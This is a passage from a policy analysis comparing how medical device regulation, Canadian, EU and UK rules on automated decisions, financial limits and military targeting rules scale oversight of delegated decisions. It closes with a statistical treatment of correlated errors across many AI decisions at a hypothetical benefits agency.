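The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises about 1,700 generic types of device, according to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. It assigns each type to one of three classes, depending on how much control it takes to be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists what each class requires:

- **Class I** (low to moderate risk) needs only general controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and reports of adverse events. Some devices, including manual toothbrushes, are exempt from part of these.
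- **Class II** (moderate to high risk) adds special controls, which are usually specific to the type of device. Examples are performance standards, patient registries and surveillance after sale.
- **Class III** (high risk) adds premarket approval, so the manufacturer has to submit evidence for its own device and wait for FDA's decision.

A device's class reflects both how dangerous it is and how well regulators understand it. FDA can put a device in class II only when it knows enough to write suitable special controls. A new type of device with no counterpart from before 1976 automatically starts in class III, and its maker can ask FDA to move it to a lower class. The benefits agency could likewise keep any new kind of decision in the strictest tier until someone can name the controls that would make it safe.

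### The regulators' matrix and the EU's Rule 11

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which the US and EU regulators belong, published a framework in 2014 for software that is a medical device in its own right. It sorts software into four categories, with IV the highest, by how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays:

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
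|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. A program's output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it guides the next step, for instance by detecting early signs of disease, and "informs" care if it adds information that doesn't require prompt action. In January 2025 the forum added guidance on describing a program's purpose and the risks particular to software.

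EU law sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11, in an annex to *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), covers software. According to the rule as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of a person's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause "death or an irreversible deterioration" of a person's health.

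Rule 11 uses reversibility to separate its two highest classes. Serious illness is a class IIb harm if the patient recovers and a class III harm if they never do. Neither US law nor the IMDRF matrix draws that line so directly. But the rule's classes depend only on what harm a decision may cause, regardless of how likely that harm is, and a wrong diagnosis of almost any disease may eventually kill someone. In their guidance, the EU's national authorities therefore interpret the rule using the IMDRF matrix, which usually gives a lower class.

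### One sepsis alert under all three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Suppose a program scans hospital records and alerts a doctor when a patient shows early signs. The doctor examines the patient and decides whether to give antibiotics.

| Scheme | Class of the alert | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US | II of I–III | FDA has written special controls for this type of software |
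| IMDRF | III of I–IV | The condition is critical and the output drives care |
| EU, wording of Rule 11 | III, the highest | A missed case may cause death |
| EU, Rule 11 read with the guidance | IIb, the second highest | The output drives care but doesn't make the diagnosis |

The US entry dates from April 2024, when the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore and created a class II device type for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. Class III is the highest class in the US and the EU but the second-highest category in the IMDRF matrix.

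The EU may soon change its rule. In December 2025 the European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that several requirements for devices were out of proportion to the risks, and that the cost could lead manufacturers to withdraw products patients need. It also described a shortage of notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify higher-class devices. Very few were ready when the current rules took effect, which created bottlenecks. An agency that sends too many decisions to its strictest tier could run short of approvers in the same way.

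A Commission official quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, said the new Rule 11 should match the IMDRF matrix more closely and keep software with limited effects on patients out of the higher classes. The consultancy deGRANDSON expects most medical software to fall to class I, where manufacturers certify their own products, but Solicitors Journal expects almost all of it to stay in class IIa or above (*EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*). The sepsis alert would probably be in class IIb, since the dispute is mainly about software for less serious conditions.

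As of early December 2026, the old wording still applies. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported in June that member states broadly supported the proposal, though several worried about the combined effect of the simplifications. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament will vote this month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

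### Where the number of patients counts

None of the three schemes classifies devices by the number of patients. US law judges a device by its effect on the people it is intended for and weighs the probable benefit against the probable risk of injury. Rule 11 refers to "a person's state of health". The IMDRF framework comes a little closer, because it also treats a condition as critical if prompt action is vital to limit harm to public health.

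The EU has separate classes for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood, and these classes also consider risk to public health. According to the European Commission's proposal, they run from A (low individual and low public health risk) to D (high on both). A test that screens donated blood for HIV belongs in class D, since a missed infection can pass to whoever receives the blood. But the class doesn't depend on how many people take the test, so a cholesterol test wouldn't reach class D even if everyone in Europe took one.

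There is a good argument for leaving the number of patients out of a device's classification. If a device does each patient more good than harm on average, giving it to a thousand times as many patients multiplies the good along with the harm, so a standard strict enough for one patient is also strict enough for a million.

Some other parts of device law do depend on the number of people affected. The US humanitarian device exemption, for example, covers devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people in the country each year, a limit Congress raised from 4,000 in 2016. The manufacturer must show that the device poses no unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk of injury, but it needn't prove that the device is effective. The exemption exists because a trial with 900 participants would need more than a tenth of all the people affected in a year, and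 few companies would pay for one with so small a market. Manufacturers can therefore provide less evidence when there are few patients, although the harm to each patient may be just as grave.

Recalls have their own classes, numbered in the opposite direction, so class I is the most urgent. In a class I recall, the product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. In a class II recall, the harm is temporary or medically reversible, or serious harm is unlikely. To choose the class, FDA considers how likely and how serious the harm is and which groups are exposed, such as children or surgical patients. Manufacturers also report how many devices they distributed, which determines how much work the recall will be, but a fault in 50 implants can get the same class as a fault in 50,000.

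The EU sets manufacturers' deadlines for reporting incidents partly by the potential for wide harm. Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious deterioration. They have two days to report a serious public health threat, which is an incident that creates an imminent risk of death or serious illness and may cause significant illness or death in the population. A single death can therefore have a later deadline than a fault that hasn't killed anyone but could harm many people.

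EU manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in incidents that aren't serious enough to report one by one. The benefits agency could use a similar rule. If caseworkers usually overturn ten denials a day and the number rises to twenty, someone would have to look for a cause, even if none of the twenty looked urgent.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. An external validation tests a model on patients whose data was not used to develop it.

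The researchers used records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. They identified the stays in which patients developed sepsis, then checked whether the model's score had reached the hospital's alert threshold beforehand.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

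The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 83% of stays without sepsis (its specificity). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The alerts might have helped most with patients whom doctors hadn't already treated in time, but they identified only 183 of those patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Doctors recognised many of the 1,709 cases themselves, so a missed alert didn't always mean a missed diagnosis. The study also covered only one health system, and Epic objected that it left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. Even so, the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest much less well than expected from Epic's own figures. Epic later released a new version that hospitals could train on their own patients.

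FDA hadn't reviewed the model before hospitals adopted it, so it had no US class. If FDA had put it in class II, the class would have been the same whether one hospital used it or hundreds did. This matters because some faults are noticeable only across many cases. Suppose an update had lowered the model's sensitivity from 33% to 30%. At Michigan Medicine, that would have meant about 77 more missed cases over the ten and a half months of the study, or one every four days. The staff would have had little chance of noticing, because the model already missed about five a day there. Across a hundred health systems of that size, the same update would have led to 7,700 more missed cases.

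A shared model can also go wrong in many places at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose 43% in early 2020, while the hospitals' patient numbers fell 35%. Some of the new alerts may have been useful, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But staff at all 24 hospitals faced a sudden change in the model's behaviour during the same few weeks.

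Good and harm may both grow with the number of users, but an external validation to find out which is larger costs about the same however many people it protects, as does an official's review of a rule change. The number of users is therefore a reason to demand more testing before release and closer monitoring afterwards, even if it is no reason to raise the class. The benefits agency could base the accuracy it requires for each claimant on the severity of the possible harm, and decide how much to spend on checking that accuracy based on the number of claimants.

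FDA partly addresses new model versions in guidance from December 2024, under which a manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In effect, FDA approves the limits of a series of rule decisions in advance. This approach could also suit an agency whose AI regularly proposes small adjustments to a threshold.

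### Why a device's class doesn't set its autonomy

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The program then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

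*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten sites and could compare the program's result with an expert reading for 819 of them. The program detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 90%. The paper's main results correct for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients and put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%.

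FDA put this autonomous program in class II in 2018. At the time, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms was in class III, a higher class, even though a radiologist examined every image. FDA moved the mammogram software to class II in January 2020.

The eye program can work without a doctor because other controls limit how serious its errors can be. It does one narrow task, and each of its 65 false alarms in the trial would have sent a patient to a specialist. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next annual screening may catch a missed case in time, though some of the 25 people it missed could have lost sight while they waited. FDA's special controls for this type of software include clinical evidence of accuracy, training for the people who take the photographs, and a protocol for deciding which technical changes could affect safety.

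Class and autonomy are loosely related. US law doesn't treat some software as a medical device if it gives health professionals recommendations whose basis they can review themselves, so human judgement can keep a program out of the scheme altogether. FDA's 2022 guidance nevertheless counted sepsis alerts as devices, and a doctor who has minutes to respond can hardly review how a model reached its score. In January 2026, FDA revised its approach and relaxed it for some programs that offer a single recommendation. The IMDRF matrix also puts a program in a higher category if people act directly on its output. But a program can be in the top category even if a doctor confirms every diagnosis, and a program that runs alone can be in a low one.

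### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in January 2026 changes an AI system's autonomy while keeping its task the same. The system, built by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), 192 drugs are eligible. The system can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. State and federal law wouldn't normally let an AI program do this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

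Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes a twelve-month pilot in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after the renewal is sent. The doctor moves from approver to something close to an observer on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, though the drugs and the danger of a wrong renewal stay the same. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same two numbers, but Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then 10% of later cases.

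With 250 patients in all and 192 drugs, the pilot's first phase covers an average of 1.3 patients per drug, so it can't show that the system handles any particular drug safely. With 250 renewals per category, doctors would see a fair number of cases of each kind. Even for the system as a whole, 250 cases are few. A fault that made 1 in 200 renewals dangerous would have about a 29% chance of not appearing in the first 250. Doctronic's founders have suggested that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients with one renewal each, the same fault would endanger about 100.

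The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in about 6% of all cases, the system would have renewed a prescription when the doctor disagreed. Some of these disagreements may reflect caution more than danger, and the sample was small. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state's AI office has begun an independent review.

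Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the AI office replied that the pilot was still in phase one, with a doctor reviewing every recommendation. That review addresses the risk to current patients, but not whether the evidence will justify the next phase, which under the published terms begins once the system has handled a set number of patients. A benefits agency that copied the design would do better to make the move depend on results as well, such as a maximum share of renewals or denials that reviewers reject, and to set that share before the first case comes in.

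## Limits on delegated authority in government, finance and the military

A medical device's class depends mainly on what can happen to one patient, but rules for delegating authority in government, finance and the armed forces more often involve a total, such as the money at risk or the number of people likely to die. Canada has delegation rules specifically for automated decisions, although the number of people affected plays only a small part in them.

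### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board is a committee of Canadian cabinet ministers that oversees how the federal government is run. Since 2020, most federal departments have had to follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* when software makes a decision about a client or helps an official make one. The directive covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. Before a department puts a system into use, it has to find out which of four levels the system belongs to. In the 2023 text, the levels work like this:

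| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration | Final decision on each case | Approval to run the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may decide | None |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide | None |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must decide | Deputy head, the official who runs the department |
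| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

The last two columns cover different kinds of authority. Deciding a claim is a case decision, while putting a system into use is a rule decision. If the benefits agency's AI were rated Level III, the head of the agency would approve the system once, and a caseworker would then make the final decision on every claim. On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, the AI could operate at level 4 at most, and the agency would have to list every claim decision as consequential.

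The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. The 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and it kept the approvals by the deputy head and the Treasury Board. It added approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, where staff would also take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system.

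Another change in the draft would require departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and to use those records to find and correct problems. This could help with errors that recur across many cases.

### How the assessment produces a level

A department doesn't pick a level by reading the descriptions. It fills in a questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the points is at Level I, one with 26% to 50% is at Level II, one with 51% to 75% is at Level III, and anything higher is at Level IV. With invented answers, the benefits agency's score might look like this:

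| Area | Maximum | Agency's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including whether it serves disadvantaged groups | 22 | 12 |
| System, including who developed it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm, including whether anyone can explain its outputs | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact, including reversibility and duration | 52 | 30 |
| Data, including personal information | 55 | 31 |
| **Total** | **169** | **95** |

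The 95 points are 56% of the maximum, so the system is at Level III and a person has to decide every claim. But another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover measures that reduce risk, such as consultations, audit trails and a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can take 15% off its risk score. If the agency earned 62 of them, its risk score would drop to about 81, or 48%, and the AI could decide claims alone. If it earned only 61, perhaps because its documentation was weaker, it would get no deduction and a person would have to decide all 2,000 claims a day.

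The total also combines points for very different things, and questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be at Level II. Under this scoring, a system with grave and irreversible effects could decide cases without a person, even though the directive describes Level II effects as moderate and likely reversible.

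Few real systems would score that way, since software that can seriously harm people usually handles sensitive data about them too. The weakness is still worth avoiding. The UN definition of a severe impact and the TrustX scoring form avoid it by letting one very bad rating decide the result.

Under the Canadian instruction, departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A department that has studied its system less can therefore end up with a lower level and fewer controls. By contrast, Waghmare and Sufi treat any action their system doesn't recognise as irreversible.

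Outside experts correct some of these mistakes. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to check the answers and the level first, and to wait until the department has dealt with any discrepancy before continuing. Systems at Levels II and III need at least one expert reviewer, and systems at Level IV need at least two, who write independent reports. Level I systems don't need a review, so if a department wrongly places a system at Level I, it misses the review that would probably have corrected its level.

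### What the number of clients changes

The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) doesn't cover how many people a system affects or how many decisions it makes. The closest it comes is a question about the proportion of clients the system will be applied to. An agency that used AI for all 300 recipients of a small grant would choose the highest answer, 100%, while a benefits agency that used it for 80,000 of its 400,000 claimants would choose the lowest, 0 to 25%.

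The size of a programme therefore doesn't raise a system's score, but departments can still add their own checks. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning system in the national employment insurance programme that lets officers focus more on critical tasks. Staff check a random selection of the claims for which the system predicts no change in benefit. This check is well chosen because officers would otherwise not notice errors in those claims.

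Large numbers do count in one place, the frequency of reviews. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that departments may review an assessment more often if a system handles high volumes or affects many clients, if its environment changes quickly, or if it is at Level III or IV. As with medical software, wider use is a reason for more checking. But the directive sets no review interval, and a department can review a widely used system often without ever reducing its autonomy.

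A change in who is affected can also bring an old system under the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a system from before April 2020 as new if the department changes the client population or upgrades what the system can do. Retraining a model doesn't count unless it significantly changes how the model functions. But a benefits agency may learn only after a release that the retrained model misreads one kind of payslip.

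The directive's scope is wide enough to include tools like the UK Home Office's visa system, which officials said didn't decide anything. It covers sorting applications by criteria a machine has worked out and giving an officer a score or summary. The scope is narrower for decisions about rules, because the guide excludes AI that supports policy decisions and only encourages departments to comply voluntarily. An AI that estimates whether one claimant is committing fraud would be covered, but if a separate AI proposed the threshold for all 400,000 claimants, the agency could argue that this second AI was supporting policy. The claims system would still need an updated assessment if the new threshold changed its functionality, but that assessment wouldn't settle who may choose the threshold.

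The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed text on unacceptable uses of AI that would have departments consider "cumulative impacts of AI on individuals, groups or communities". The proposal included no method for adding up those impacts, and the claims system's score would be the same after a year of wrongful denials as in its first week.

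### The EU's factors and the UK's single data subject

The European Commission weighs the breadth and reversibility factors in Article 7 of the EU AI Act when it considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk category. It can add a use only in an area the Act already lists, such as education or essential services, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already in the category.

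To assess breadth, the Commission considers whether the harm could affect multiple persons or fall disproportionately on a particular group. The Act doesn't specify a number, so harm to two people and harm to 400,000 both qualify, though the Commission can give the second more weight. The reversibility factor is stricter. An outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights can't count as easy to reverse, even if a technical remedy exists. On the Canadian form, the benefits agency could rate a wrongful denial "likely reversible" because a caseworker can reopen the claim. Under Article 7, that argument would fail if the denial had harmed the claimant's fundamental rights.

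The Article 7 factors also include how autonomously the AI acts, whether a person can override it, and how large its benefits are likely to be. There is no formula for combining them. The Commission uses them to decide what belongs in the category, which already includes the benefits agency's system, but they don't determine which decisions an agency should delegate. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for systems in the category to December 2027 but didn't turn the factors into a score or tiers that an agency could use.

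The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines significant decisions by their effect on an individual. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person whose data an organisation uses. If the organisation makes such a decision without meaningful human involvement, it must tell the person and let them comment on the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. For example, an AI could decide a disability claim alone only with the claimant's explicit consent, or if a contract or the law provided a basis and there was also a substantial public interest.

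An automated denial of the fruit picker's claim would be a significant decision whether she was the only claimant or one of 400,000. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, uses an automated decision about a benefit as an example in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Human involvement is meaningful only if a trained person with the authority to change the outcome considers each decision before it takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count, and neither do spot checks, because they miss some decisions. An agency that relied on random checks like those in Canada's employment insurance system would still need the full safeguards for every significant decision.

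The guidance does deal with scale in one respect. When similar decisions affect some people significantly and others hardly at all, the ICO tells organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can accurately separate the two groups. If the benefits agency couldn't tell which 60,000 claimants had earnings irregular enough for averaging to matter, it would have to apply the safeguards to all 400,000. The rule depends on whether the agency can identify those claimants, however many there are.

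Decisions that set rules are harder to fit into a law about individual data subjects. A new fraud threshold is not about any particular person, so the safeguards begin only when the AI uses it to stop someone's payment. That person has the right to object, but the law sets no minimum rank for the official who changes the threshold. The ICO's draft also excludes software that merely applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept. A government might have tried to describe Robodebt's averaging that way, although the ICO separately lists refusing a benefit as a decision with legal effect.

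### Adding up purchases, loans and trades

Rules about money have dealt with totals for much longer, because splitting a large sum into small ones is an obvious way around a limit. US federal purchasing rules forbid officials to split one requirement into smaller purchases merely to stay below a threshold. Since October 2025, the simplest procedure, which usually doesn't require seeking competing offers, has covered most purchases of up to $15,000. An office that needs 60 desks at $700 each, or $42,000 in total, would break the rule if it placed three separate orders of 20 desks, at $14,000 each, just to stay under that limit.

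If an office orders 20 desks in January and then hires more people than it expected, a second order in June is a new requirement. The rule against splitting purchases to avoid a limit therefore depends on what officials knew they needed and why they divided the purchase. Auditors can look for signs of splitting, such as several payments to one supplier within a few days, but they still have to work out the officials' purpose. This test works poorly for an AI agent, which can split a mailing into 10,000 emails without intending to avoid a limit.

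Bank regulation relies on links between borrowers instead. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and can absorb losses while the bank keeps operating. The purpose is to make sure that the sudden failure of one borrower can't bring the bank down. Several borrowers count as one if either of two conditions holds:

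- One of them controls the others, for example by owning more than half of the voting shares.
- They depend on each other economically, so that if one ran into financial trouble, the others would probably have difficulty repaying too.

For example, a bank with $2 billion of Tier 1 capital has a limit of $500 million. It might have lent to a carmaker and to two suppliers that sell most of their parts to that carmaker and couldn't easily find other customers.

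| Borrower | Loan | Share of Tier 1 capital |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | $300 million | 15% |
| Supplier of seats | $150 million | 7.5% |
| Supplier of brakes | $120 million | 6% |
| **All three as one exposure** | **$570 million** | **28.5%** |

Each loan is well within the limit, but together they exceed it by $70 million. The limit applies even if different loan officers approved the loans in different years and no one meant to avoid it. If the brake supplier found enough other customers to survive the carmaker's failure, the bank could count it separately, and the remaining exposure would be $450 million, or 22.5%.

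Finding such links takes work, so banks only have to look for economic dependence when their exposure to a single borrower exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. A bank could have a hundred small loans to shops that all rely on the same factory town and never have to combine them. The limit also isn't designed for risks shared by a whole region or industry, which supervisors deal with separately. Connected exposure is still a promising model for AI decisions that share a common cause.

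Trading rules can limit the combined total of many transactions without requiring anyone to establish why they belong together. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to a market must have controls that stop certain orders before they reach it. One control has to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total for credit or capital. Others have to reject individual orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule doesn't set the limits, so each broker has to choose its own and be able to defend them.

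Suppose a broker rejects any order above $1 million and allows one customer a total of $20 million. A fault in the customer's software then sends 10,000 orders of $5,000 each. Every order is below $1 million, so the limit on single orders would let the customer buy $50 million of shares. The $20 million limit blocks every order after the 4,000th, even if nobody has noticed the fault.

The trading firm Knight Capital had no effective stop of this kind on 1 August 2012. After a faulty software update, its system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. According to the SEC, which fined Knight $12 million in 2013, the account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automated control connected that limit to the firm's overall exposure. Staff had also received 97 automated emails mentioning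 an error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Similarly, an aggregate limit for the benefits agency might stop the AI from denying more than a set number of claims in a day until someone had looked at a sample. The limit would catch a fault that raised the number of denials, whether it came from a misread payslip format or a badly drafted instruction, but it would miss one that led the AI to deny the usual number of claims and choose the wrong ones. It would also interrupt legitimate work on busy days, and if it were set very low, people would have to check large numbers of correct decisions.

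### Strikes that need a higher commander

Military targeting has the closest existing example of authority that depends on how many people a decision affects. Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians it is likely to kill. Under some US rules of engagement, a commander could approve the strike if the estimate was at or below a set number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimate was higher, a more senior commander or a political leader had to decide.

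During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all of them were approved. The report therefore gives no example of a strike that the rule prevented, though commanders may have dropped or redesigned their weakest proposals to avoid having to defend them to Rumsfeld.

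Critics argue that a cut-off for expected civilian deaths turns into a permission, because an officer who is busy or under pressure may treat any estimate below it as good enough. The law of armed conflict sets no acceptable number of civilian deaths. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A strike expected to kill five civilians can therefore be unlawful if the target has little military value, even if the cut-off is 30.

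Defenders reply that the number only determines who decides. The junior commander still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive and refuse if so, and the senior commander has to make the same judgement about a larger strike. This describes the rule correctly but doesn't fully answer the criticism, which is about how people behave once they have a number. A benefits agency could have the same problem if it sent every decision affecting more than 1,000 people to a director. Staff might come to assume that a decision affecting 900 needed no particular care, so the agency would have to state separately what makes a decision unacceptable at any size.

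A cut-off for single strikes also does not limit total deaths. Forty strikes that are each expected to kill five civilians add up to 200 expected deaths, but none of them would have needed Rumsfeld's approval. At least one military has briefly limited the total. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that in October 2023 the Israeli military had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. According to the newspaper, an order also set a daily cap of 500 on the number of civilians endangered by all strikes in Gaza, but the military lifted it after two days, leaving no fixed limit on the total.

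Such a rule depends on the estimate, and a low estimate keeps the decision with the people who want to go ahead. Military staff can miss civilians who are inside a building or arrive after the last surveillance. Similarly, if an AI estimated how many people its own proposals would affect, an estimate of 900 would let it or its immediate supervisor proceed, while an estimate of 1,100 would not. The benefits agency can reduce this problem by having someone else count the affected people from the register of claimants, and by comparing past estimates with the number of people whose payments actually changed.

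## How correlated errors add up across many small decisions

The benefits agency's AI makes 100,000 claim decisions in 50 working days. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the agency should expect 1,000 errors on average, whether the errors are unrelated or all come from one misread payslip format. But if they share a cause, the actual number in any one period can be far from 1,000.

### The variance of the total

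Let *n* be the number of decisions, *p* the chance that a given decision is wrong, and *r* the correlation between errors in any two decisions. Each decision scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.

1. The score of one decision has variance p(1 − p).
2. By the definition of correlation, the scores of two decisions have covariance r × p(1 − p).
3. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n decisions and n(n − 1) ordered pairs.

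Adding these up gives:

variance of total errors = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

If an AI makes *n* decisions, each with probability *p* of being wrong, the expected number of errors is *np*, regardless of the correlation *r* between any two errors. The variance is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], so across 100,000 decisions, a correlation of just 0.00001 about doubles the variance compared with independent errors.

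If each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, even a correlation of 0.01 between errors means that once one decision is wrong, the chance that another is wrong roughly doubles, to about 2%. This chance is p + r(1 − p), where p is the error rate and r is the correlation.

Calculating the chance of a very bad period requires more than the variance. The table is based on the assumption that each ten-week period has its own error rate, which depends on the model version, data and rules in use, and that decisions within the period go wrong independently at that rate. The rate varies between periods according to a beta distribution with a mean of 1%, a common choice of distribution for quantities between 0 and 1.

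| 100,000 decisions, 1% wrong on average | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that another decision is wrong, if one is | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Expected errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 31 | 995 | 3,150 |
| Effective number of independent decisions | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of fewer than 100 errors | almost 0 | 10% | 68% |
| Chance of more than 2,000 errors | almost 0 | 14% | 12% |
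| Chance of more than 5,000 errors | almost 0 | 0.6% | 6% |

If the errors in any two of *n* decisions have correlation *r*, the overall error rate varies as much as it would for n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent decisions. This effective number rises toward a limit of 1/r as *n* grows. At r = 0.01, the error rate across an agency's 100,000 decisions varies about as much as it would across 100 independent ones, and doubling the caseload would hardly change that.

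The AI is slightly less likely to make more than 2,000 errors in a period at r = 0.1 than at r = 0.01, because the errors cluster in fewer, worse periods. At r = 0.1, it makes fewer than 100 errors in about two periods out of three, so in those periods it appears to be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. An agency that loosened its checks after one such period would be badly underestimating the risk.

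A tier based on single decisions would be the same for all three columns, because in each one a denial affects one household, has a 1% chance of being wrong and is equally easy to reverse on its own.

Here, 5,000 errors are more than five times as bad as 1,000, because staff can reopen only about 4,000 claims before evictions begin. The columns are therefore not equally bad, even for someone who counts only expected harm, as Evans and Verlander recommend.

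### What the correlation leaves out

The 14% chance of more than 2,000 errors in the table depends on assuming a beta distribution. Suppose instead that 19 periods in 20 have about 770 errors each, and that a faulty release causes about 5,300 in the other. The average is still 1,000 and the correlation is still 0.01, but the chance of more than 2,000 errors falls to 5%. The chance of more than 5,000 is also 5%, about eight times the figure in the table.

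*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) similarly proves that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a whole group fails at once. Chen also gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. Still, an agency that has estimated *r* should also ask what could make most of its decisions wrong at once.

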